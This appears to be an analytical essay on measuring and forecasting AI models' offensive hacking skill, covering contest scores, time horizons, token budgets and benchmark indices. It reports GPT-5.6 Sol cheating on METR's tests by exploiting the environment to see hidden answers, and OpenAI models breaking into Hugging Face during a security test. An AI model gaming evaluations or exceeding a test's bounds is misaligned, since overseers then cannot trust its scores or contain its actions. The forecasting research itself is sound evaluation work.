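A scaffold can badly distort an agent's score. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 19 of 20 tasks in the first contest of March 2025, but only 5 of 62 at Cyber Apocalypse a week later. About two thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse tasks required an agent to interact with other machines, and Palisade had not built its scaffold for that. CAI, which could interact with other machines, solved four times as many tasks there.

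No single scaffold works best for every model. In the Cybench paper, giving models a more flexible command terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%, with three attempts each. Tang and colleagues found large differences between agent designs with strong models, but every design did about equally badly with weaker ones.

More development time does not guarantee a better score. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their scaffold before the first March contest. Another entrant spent 17 hours, and both solved 19 tasks. Petrov and Volkov, whose own prize pool was $7,500, suggest paying prizes for the best agent so that many teams search for a good scaffold at once.

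Giving a model more attempts at each task also raises its score. With the basic scaffold, GPT-4o solved 30% of InterCode-CTF tasks in one attempt (pass@1) and 50% within ten (pass@10). If every task had an independent 30% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved 97%. The model evidently failed many of the same tasks every time.

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, since a better scaffold might reveal it. Scores can also rise because of better models, better scaffolds, or both. Running old and new models with the same scaffold and token budget shows how much of the gain comes from the models, though it may understate what either model could do with a scaffold built for it.

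### Solvable tasks and absent defenders

Contestants know that each task has a solution. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that solves every Cybench task, to make sure none was broken. A researcher examining real software has no such assurance and may spend days on code with no usable flaw. Contest scores also don't measure false alarms, because a wrong flag usually carries no penalty.

Private tasks and live contests share this weakness. Opus 4.8 solved 20 of the 23 Cybench tasks in the audit without cheating, but produced no complete exploits in Anthropic's internal test on open-source software. Irregular reported a similar gap in late 2025. Models were good at bounded puzzles but often lost track of a plan or failed to change course in larger, less predictable settings.

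Ordinary contest tasks also have no defenders trying to stop the model, so it can succeed with methods that would be quickly noticed in a real attack. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, 4.8% of logs contained a success that came from crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. A crash would alert almost any defender. In April 2026, AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, because its simulated networks had no active defenders.

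By December that objection had less force against the newest models, because GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's hardened Zero Energy range.

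## How long a hacking task AI can complete

Researchers also measure a model's hacking skill by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled AISI's own and the model had 2.5 million tokens for each.

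METR, a research non-profit, devised the measure for software engineering. The engineer Sean Peters, the non-profit Lyptus Research and AISI have since applied it to hacking. A horizon is based on how long a task would take a person, regardless of how long the model takes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against misreading it as the time an agent can work unattended.

### How testers estimate a horizon

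Testers first need to know how long each task takes a person. METR's current set has 228 software tasks, and people made about four timed attempts at a typical one, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

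The models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, the testers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here β is the task's difficulty, which METR's method takes to be the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. The model's ability, θ, is on the same scale, and the parameter a sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different tests.

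When β equals θ, the chance of success is exactly 50%, so θ gives the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
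| 4 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If a is the same for every model, the ratio between the two horizons stays fixed and both double at the same pace. AISI's November 2025 estimate fits that pattern, with a doubling time of eight months at both success rates.

Finally, the testers plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and fit a line. If the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line, the horizon itself grows exponentially:

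H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. The method does not guarantee that the line will stay straight. AISI describes its own curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction or a fixed law.

### The first estimate

Sean Peters (2025) published the earliest of the three studies, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, in July 2025. He did it as a hobby, at his own expense, and called it a rough research note. It used 552 tasks from five benchmarks:

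| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Very short terminal commands | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds |
| NL2Bash | Turning plain English into commands | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | Contest tasks for school students | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes |
| NYU CTF | University contest tasks | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours |
| Cybench | Professional contest tasks | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours |

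Each model attempted each task once, with at most 15 or 25 actions per contest task, depending on the benchmark. Peters fitted the trend to seven leading models, from GPT-2 in November 2019 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. The horizon doubled about every five months, and the best models could complete six-minute tasks half the time.

Peters wrote that the horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years, but his figures give a slightly earlier date. If the horizon starts at six minutes and doubles exactly every five months, it reaches 168 hours after about four and a half years, and a 40-hour working week after a little over three and a half.

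The study's main weakness was its data on how long the tasks take humans. Only Cybench had measured times, which were the first solve times from the original contests. Peters estimated almost all the others, mostly with help from an AI model, and he relied on the model more for longer tasks. The results were also noisy. The small model o4-mini narrowly beat o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters attributed this mainly to chance, because each model had one attempt per task and there were few long tasks.

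Six minutes was about a tenth of METR's horizon for software engineering at the time. Part of that gap probably comes from comparing models with faster people. Some of the world's best contest teams set Cybench's first solve times, and Peters used those times to calibrate his estimates for other contest tasks. If the winning team needs six minutes for a task that would take an ordinary professional an hour, a model that can just manage it gets a horizon of six minutes instead of an hour. On the forum LessWrong, Peters agreed that this could explain much of the difference.

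### The Lyptus study

In a November 2025 update, Peters announced a larger study led by Jack Payne. They planned to add tests based on real vulnerabilities, run each model several times per task and pay a professional for better time estimates. The project grew into Lyptus Research, a non-profit based in Australia. The project cost about $70,000, including about $10,000 for the experts, according to Peters's comment on the Manifund page for one of his grants, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*.

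The finished study, *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons* (2026), used the same five benchmarks plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym, both of which use real vulnerabilities. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the times for a new set of 291 tasks. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered them tasks matched to their skills, so their times should be closer to a suitable specialist's than to an average security worker's.

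Jack Clark quotes the study's main results in *Import AI 452* (2026). The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours, both above the two trend lines. GLM-5, the newest open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models.

The Lyptus doubling time of 5.7 months and Peters's of five months cover different periods. Peters's trend line starts in 2019, and the comparable Lyptus figure is 9.8 months, almost twice as long as his. Their results also differ on how long a task AI could complete at a given date. Going back eight months from 3.1 hours, with a doubling time of 5.7 months, gives about 70 minutes for mid-2025, when Peters had measured six minutes. At that rate, the gap equals about 20 months of progress.

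Lyptus gave models a budget of two million tokens per task, which may have allowed much more work than Peters's limit of 25 actions. The human times for Cybench tasks also differ. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial summary of the Lyptus report, gives a range of 37 minutes to 6.3 hours, while Peters's range was 2 minutes to 25 hours. The easiest Cybench tasks therefore count as much longer in the Lyptus report, which raises the horizon of any model that can solve them.

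The narrower range also slows the measured growth. Cybench's shortest and longest tasks are about nine and a half doublings apart on Peters's scale but only about three on the Lyptus scale. The same progress would therefore give a doubling time almost three times as long under the Lyptus timings. This comparison is rough because Lyptus may have left out some of the tasks at either end, but it shows that a doubling time depends on the human timings as well as on the models.

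Estimates also disagree about the earliest models. If the horizon doubled every five months and reached six minutes in mid-2025, GPT-2's horizon would be under a tenth of a second, shorter than any task Peters used. The Lyptus chart starts with GPT-2 at about 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Tasks that short involve typing commands, and success at them is weak evidence of hacking skill. The trend since 2024 is a better basis for a forecast, although it includes fewer models.

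### The UK institute's estimates

AISI uses its own set of narrow cyber tasks, each testing a skill such as web exploitation or working out how a compiled program behaves. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon. Every model gets the same simple scaffold and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Leaving out any one model changed the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the faster pace.

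The two estimates soon lead to very different forecasts. On the older estimate, the horizon doubles every eight months, or grows about 2.8-fold a year, so a 16-minute horizon would reach 45 minutes after one year and just over two hours after two. On the newer estimate, it doubles every 4.7 months, or grows about 5.9-fold a year, so the same horizon would reach 94 minutes after one year and just over nine hours after two.

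| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Not stated | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

In May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both of its earlier trends. AISI's collection included six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

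Sonnet 4.5 came out about six months before Mythos Preview and had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Extending that to April 2026 gives 27 minutes if the horizon doubles every eight months, and 39 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out, so a forecast based on the best model would have been higher, but it would have needed to be more than ten times as high as either of these to reach eight hours.

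AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The models came out within weeks of each other, so they show how far the horizon had risen by that spring but very little about how fast it was rising afterwards. A forecaster would need results from several later models, tested on longer tasks, to tell which it was.

The published doubling times cover progress only up to the spring of 2026, because AISI's later results measure progress in other ways. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compares models by their success rates on 70 of AISI's narrow tasks. AISI's December post on the Zero Energy range describes a rapid advance since April, which is compatible with either explanation.

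### Too few long tasks

Testers can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks. If it completes every task up to 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest, a curve with a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one with a horizon of 200, so the results give a lower limit but no useful upper limit. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came close to completing every task. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six long tasks every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

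AISI shows the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. This works well when a model both succeeds and fails often enough, but if it almost never fails on long tasks, the samples also contain almost no failures, so AISI cannot use them to estimate where the model's performance would start to decline.

Six tasks are also a small sample of the long tasks that exist. If a model can reliably do 80% of all hacking tasks of about that length, there is about a 26% chance that it can reliably do all six tasks in a random sample. If it can do 90% of them, the chance is 53%. Running the model repeatedly on the same six tasks doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it is about the tasks that AISI doesn't have.

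The human times for those tasks are also uncertain, since AISI has only a few real timings for them. If experts would need five hours for a task listed at ten, the fitted horizons of the strongest models will be too long. If only the longest tasks have such errors, the doubling time will be wrong too, because those tasks affect strong models' horizons more than weak models'. If every human time were wrong by the same factor, all the horizons would shift by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same.

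As in the live contests, the time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. In April, Mythos Preview failed about a quarter of its attempts at AISI's expert-level tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In May, it completed all of the longest tasks with a twentieth of that budget. AISI had received a newer version of the model by then, which may explain part of the difference. But AISI defines its expert level by the experience a task requires, and a task can require rare knowledge but little time, or many hours of fairly routine work.

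AISI's collection has few hard tasks. The 70 tasks it used in July are those on which it can compare models over several years. Only 8 are at expert level, while 43 are in the two easiest tiers. That mix suited the models of 2023 and 2024. Public tests also have too few hard tasks. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that Armadin's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with help from extra training and human expertise.

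Because there are too few long software tasks to test on, analysts sometimes leave the strongest models out of their horizon trends. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of fitting the trend only to models whose 50% horizon is 16 hours or less. This avoids relying on estimates the tests can't support, but it also keeps a sudden improvement among the best models from affecting the trend line, and in hacking that was the change forecasters most needed to notice.

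### The effect of token budgets

A model's horizon depends on how many tokens testers let it use per task. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That is a 3.4-fold increase, or about 1.76 doublings. At 5.7 months per doubling, raising the limit had the same effect as ten months of progress.

The 10.5-hour estimate is less reliable than the 3.1-hour one. According to the unofficial summary, the longest task in the Lyptus set takes about 6.8 hours, so the higher estimate extrapolates beyond any task the model attempted. The summary also states that Lyptus reran only the tasks GPT-5.3-Codex had failed, this time with a larger budget, so its earlier successes were not retested.

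Retrying failed tasks raises the horizon even if the extra tokens don't help. On the example curve above, a second independent attempt at every failed task would multiply the 50% horizon by about 2.4. The real effect is probably smaller, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Some of the gain that Lyptus found may still come from the extra attempt, and rerunning the same failures with two million tokens would show how much.

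AISI's tests give independent evidence that token budgets affect the measured horizon. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models succeed on so many of AISI's narrow tasks that it cannot calculate a horizon for them. AISI keeps the limit so that there are some failures to measure and so that it can compare old and new models on the same terms. It acknowledges that the limit and the simple scaffold understate what the models can do.

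The understatement matters most to a forecaster if it grows over time. If a budget limit cuts every model's horizon to a third, the trend line moves down but the doubling time stays the same. AISI found that recent models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so the limit probably understates their ability more. If the measured horizon doubles every 4.7 months, and the ratio of the large-budget horizon to the measured one doubles over a year, then the large-budget horizon doubles every 3.4 months during that year.

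Some comparisons depend less on the token budget. When AISI matched open-weight models to the closed models they most resembled, it got the same matches with 2.5 million tokens per attempt as with 50 million. Those models date from November 2025 to June 2026 and none was as capable as Mythos Preview, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

The price of a fixed number of tokens also varies by model. By AISI's figures, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would buy about 70 times as many tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A forecast of what attackers can afford would need horizons measured at a fixed price, but all three hacking studies limited tokens or actions instead.

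### From a horizon to a date

The choices of budget and period have large effects on a forecast. Suppose that, in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, someone wanted to predict when the 50% horizon would reach a 40-hour working week. The Lyptus results give four answers:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 5.7 months | Doubling every 9.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (2 million tokens) | November 2027 | February 2029 |
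| 10.5 hours (10 million tokens) | January 2027 | September 2027 |

The four dates span more than two years, although all come from the same study. They would be later if the forecast required 80% success instead of 50%. On the example curve, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the forecast would need two more doublings, which would add 11 to 20 months.

One later result suggests that the horizon measured with the larger token budget is the better starting point for a forecast. In May 2026 Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, in six of ten attempts. At 5.7 months per doubling, the standard horizon of 3.1 hours in February 2026 reaches 20 hours in May 2027, about a year after that result. The larger-budget horizon of 10.5 hours reaches 20 hours in July 2026, about two months after it. However, a single simulated network is weak evidence about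 tasks of that length in general, and AISI gave the model ten times as many tokens as Lyptus's larger budget.

Lyptus and AISI both found faster growth in recent years than over a longer period or in an earlier estimate, and in both studies the newest models were above the trend line. In early 2026, this pattern was a reason to prefer the shorter doubling times and to expect that even those might be too long. But forecasters could not have predicted the size of that spring's jump from the trends, because even AISI's fastest estimate, a doubling time of 4.1 months with one model left out, implied growth of only about 1.4 times between February and April.

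## Whether general and coding benchmarks predict hacking skill

Most new models are released with scores on coding and general benchmarks, while results on hacking tests are scarcer and often come later. If hacking skill follows from coding skill, the coding and general scores should have been enough to predict when it would appear. They were somewhat useful for contest tasks. A February 2025 forecast that used general ability to predict contest scores expected those scores about six months later than they came. Coding and general scores did not clearly predict the jump in exploit development in April 2026.

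### METR's software horizon

METR's software time horizon is the easiest coding measure to compare with the hacking results, because testers calculate both in much the same way. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. For hacking tasks, it calculated a doubling time of 4.7 months over the same period.

METR's first estimate, from March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with more tasks:

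| Period | Doubling time, older set of 170 tasks | Doubling time, newer set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the first row reuses its older results for them.

The close match between coding and hacking depends on which figures one compares. METR's doubling time for the coding horizon is 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023, but 89 days (2.9 months) since 2024. Lyptus Research, which like METR used a 50% success rate, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, so the coding horizon doubled about twice as fast over that period. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. METR thinks its doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth because its new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

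On the newer set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, whereas a doubling time of 4.2 months would have given 8 hours. By March, Cotra considered her January forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model may still have been on the old trend.

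METR's tests then became too easy for the best models. Since May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

Cheating made the newest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Some of the cheating was a kind of hacking, since the model exploited weaknesses in the test environment to see hidden answers, so a coding score that counts such attempts as successes partly measures hacking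 skill.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. Anyone predicting hacking skill from METR's time horizon would therefore have had good data until early 2026 and poor data afterwards.

### What a shared doubling time proves

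Suppose that coding and hacking horizons really do double at the same pace, every d months. The ratio between them then stays constant, and hacking reaches any given task length a fixed time after coding does:

lag = d × log₂(coding horizon / hacking horizon)

Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks and 3.2 hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks. The software horizon was 3.75 times as long, a gap of 1.9 doublings. With a doubling time (d) of 4.2 months, hacking therefore lagged coding by about eight months. If that lag held, anyone watching coding results would have had about eight months' notice before models reached the same horizon in hacking.

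Forecasting a date requires both the doubling time and the ratio of the hacking horizon to the coding horizon, and estimates of that ratio differ widely. Peters's hacking horizon in mid-2025 was about a tenth of METR's coding horizon, which implies that hacking lagged coding by 14 months. But a larger token budget more than tripled GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking horizon, and a similar gain for Opus 4.6 would cut its lag to less than a month.

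Errors in the human times affect the ratio more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which alone would move the lag by about five months. The analysis could not test whether stronger people tended to do METR's harder tasks. If they did, that could also change the doubling time.

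A shared pace of improvement is also only weak evidence that coding skill produces hacking skill. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels. Larger models and better training could be raising many skills at once, in which case hacking would keep pace with coding even if neither depended on the other.

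METR's software tasks also include some cybersecurity tasks, so its horizon is partly a measure of hacking to begin with.

Doublings of the time horizon are also not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that software tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's hacking horizon of 16 minutes falls within this 2-to-30-minute range. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, which the paper did not test, models needed little improvement for some of the doublings before 2026 and much more for the later increase past eight hours.

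Mythos Preview far exceeded the hacking trend, but adding it to METR's data shortens AISI's estimate of the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. This may not mean that the model's hacking skill improved more than its coding skill, because METR tested an early version with tasks that could not reliably measure a time horizon above 16 hours. METR could therefore have missed most of an equally large leap in coding.

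### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI approached the problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain why a single benchmark is a poor guide over several years: a bad model and an extremely bad model both score 0% on it, and most benchmarks saturate soon after models start to do well. The combined index, called the Epoch Capabilities Index, treats each score as the result of three unknowns:

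score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The formula has the same form as the time-horizon curve, but it estimates difficulty from the models' scores instead of from how long tasks take humans. The fit estimates all the values together. Models tested on two benchmarks put both on a common scale, so the index can compare two models that don't share a benchmark.

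An invented example shows why this helps. Take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 3, and set a to 1 for both:

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

The two strongest models are one percentage point apart on the easy benchmark but 15 points apart on the hard one, so they would look about equal from the easy scores alone.

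For its cyber index, Epoch AI applied a modified version of this method to about fifteen security benchmarks. They range from typing short commands to taking over a simulated network, and all but one test offence. The scores are less uniform than METR's. Most count a single attempt per task, but three count any success within 8, 12 and 16 attempts respectively. Many of the scores come from the developers. Epoch AI also had to guess some of the maximum scores. On ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, it set the maximum at 65% because the benchmark's creators thought many of the flaws could not give an attacker the required control. Any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

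Epoch AI drew a straight line through the leading scores since early 2025. In June 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview therefore reached a level in April 2026 that the line would have reached around November.

Much of the lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's set of 405 Ethereum blockchain programs that attackers had exploited. Nobody could have drawn quite the same line before April, because ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out only after early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had run into saturated tests. A forecaster with the older benchmarks would have had less evidence about exploit writing, the skill that then improved sharply.

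### Whether the jump was peculiar to hacking

A seven-month lead on a hacking index could mean that hacking skill improved faster than other skills, or that progress sped up across all skills. One later estimate supports the second explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the company's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment concluded that capabilities have since advanced about twice as fast, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

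If Anthropic's models improved at twice the old rate from October 2025 to April 2026, they made twelve months' progress in six. That would put them six months ahead of the old trend in general ability, almost the same as Mythos Preview's lead in hacking. At 1.3 times the old rate, the lead would be about two months, and at three times the old rate, it would be twelve.

On this reading, hacking skill kept pace with general ability, and forecasters mainly underestimated how fast both were improving. But the doubled rate is an average over a year and may not apply to the first half. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely. The estimate appeared in November 2026, too late to help forecast the events of April. Millidge's observation that Mythos Preview improved far more at security than at most other things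 is still evidence against this reading.

A middle position is that progress sped up only in certain fields. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures of AI ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted those fields, where a program can check the answers, and progress may have sped up less in skills that are harder to check. Hacking is also easy to check, so coding scores should predict hacking skill better than an average over all kinds of tests.

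### The two versions of Mythos Preview

Some commentators doubted that there was a jump in April, pointing out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. Epoch AI traces the disagreement partly to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had run an early checkpoint, a copy saved before Anthropic had finished developing the model, and its hacking skill was close to GPT-5.5's. The second version, which went to Project Glasswing's members on April 7, was much stronger.

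Saturation hid the rest of the difference, as in the easy column of the invented example.

AISI saw something similar in its May report, where the newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that its estimate of the best AI's abilities can change noticeably between versions of the same model.

Trend charts usually show one point per model name. If Epoch AI had plotted only the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, the model would have appeared a few months ahead of the trend line, much like GPT-5.5, and readers could easily have mistaken its lead for ordinary variation. Forecasters who use published scores need to know which version of a model produced them, but developers do not always disclose this.

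### Whether later models stayed above the old line

Later results suggest that Mythos Preview was not a one-off. Mythos 5 followed in June and was modestly better. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also far exceeded the earlier trend. The article came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. It argued, based on direct tests of hacking rather than coding scores, that the models' ability to do this should not have surprised anyone.

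A single outlier from Anthropic could reflect something peculiar to its training. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also passed the old trend line, within about three months of Anthropic's model, which makes a general change of pace more likely. However, OpenAI may have begun training its models on similar tasks.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the index to compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This comparison measures the gap between the two groups, so it doesn't show whether they were above the old line or back on it.

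AISI's Zero Energy range gives better evidence about the newest models. GPT-6 Astra solved it, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already far above the old trend in July, did not. A result on one range cannot be converted into months on Epoch AI's index, but this one is hard to reconcile with a return to the earlier pace.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the general index. That was above the trend among reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

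### A forecast from general ability

One group had published a method for predicting hacking scores from general ability more than a year before Mythos Preview. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made their forecast in two steps. They first predicted a model's general ability from its release date, and then predicted its benchmark score from its general ability:

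ability = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m × ability + n)))

The researchers measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and choose the better one. The ratings work like chess ratings, have no maximum, and were public for almost every leading model. The researchers fitted the first equation only to the best models of their time and the second to all the models they had.

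A test of the method on 38 older models and six benchmarks used earlier models to predict later ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predictions made directly from the date. None of the six benchmarks tested agents or hacking, and some of the test periods lasted only two months.

The researchers then ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with a simple scaffold. They made one forecast from these results alone and a second that added the best public scores, which came from more elaborate scaffolds. The difference could be large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The forecasts for January 2026 were:

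| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffolds | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 82% |

The second forecast is the right comparison for the actual scores, which also came from developers' best efforts. It was 6 points too high for coding and 16 points too low for hacking. Forecasters in a later survey also overestimated coding scores and underestimated hacking scores.

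The forecast errors can also be measured in months. The second forecast predicted Cybench scores of 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December, a rise in log-odds of about 0.14 a month. At that rate, models would have reached 82% in July 2026, six months later than they actually did. The same calculation for SWE-bench Verified gives October 2025 as the predicted date for 80.9%, so coding was about three months behind the forecast.

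The gap on Cybench soon widened. The researchers' central forecast for a 90% score was December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic could run. If it could also have solved one of the five missing tasks, it would have reached 90% of the full set ten months before the central date and two months before the interval began.

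A wrong forecast of general ability cannot explain both errors, because it would have pushed both scores in the same direction. The relation between general ability and at least one of the benchmarks must have changed. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed in advance that people had put far less effort into scaffolds for Cybench than for SWE-bench Verified, so the best public hacking scores were further below what models could do. This is a likely reason for the change. They also warned that reasoning models might make all their forecasts too low, which would help explain the hacking result but not the coding one.

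Faulty tasks may also keep the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified below the 100% that the researchers assumed. By the end of 2025, scores on both benchmarks were about 81%, leaving little room for a jump like the one in April. SWE-bench Verified scores could suggest that models were becoming capable programmers, but they didn't show when models would be able to write reliable exploits.

### Models that are better at one than the other

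Scores on different benchmarks usually rise together. Ruan and colleagues found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. David Owen found that average performance over many tasks was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not. Both results concern general benchmarks, and forecasting exploit writing is closer to predicting performance on an individual task than to predicting an average.

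A high correlation between coding and hacking scores would be weak evidence that coding benchmarks predict hacking skill. Newer models are better at both, so any list of models from 2023 to 2026 will show a strong correlation, even if the two skills are unrelated. A better test is whether models that are unusually good at coding for their release date are also unusually good at hacking. The published comparisons closest to this test have mixed results.

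The clearest gap is the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which were close on many general evaluations but far apart at writing exploits. Other cases are less tidy. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores on Epoch AI's indices:

| Model | General index | Software engineering index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |
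| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | Not given |

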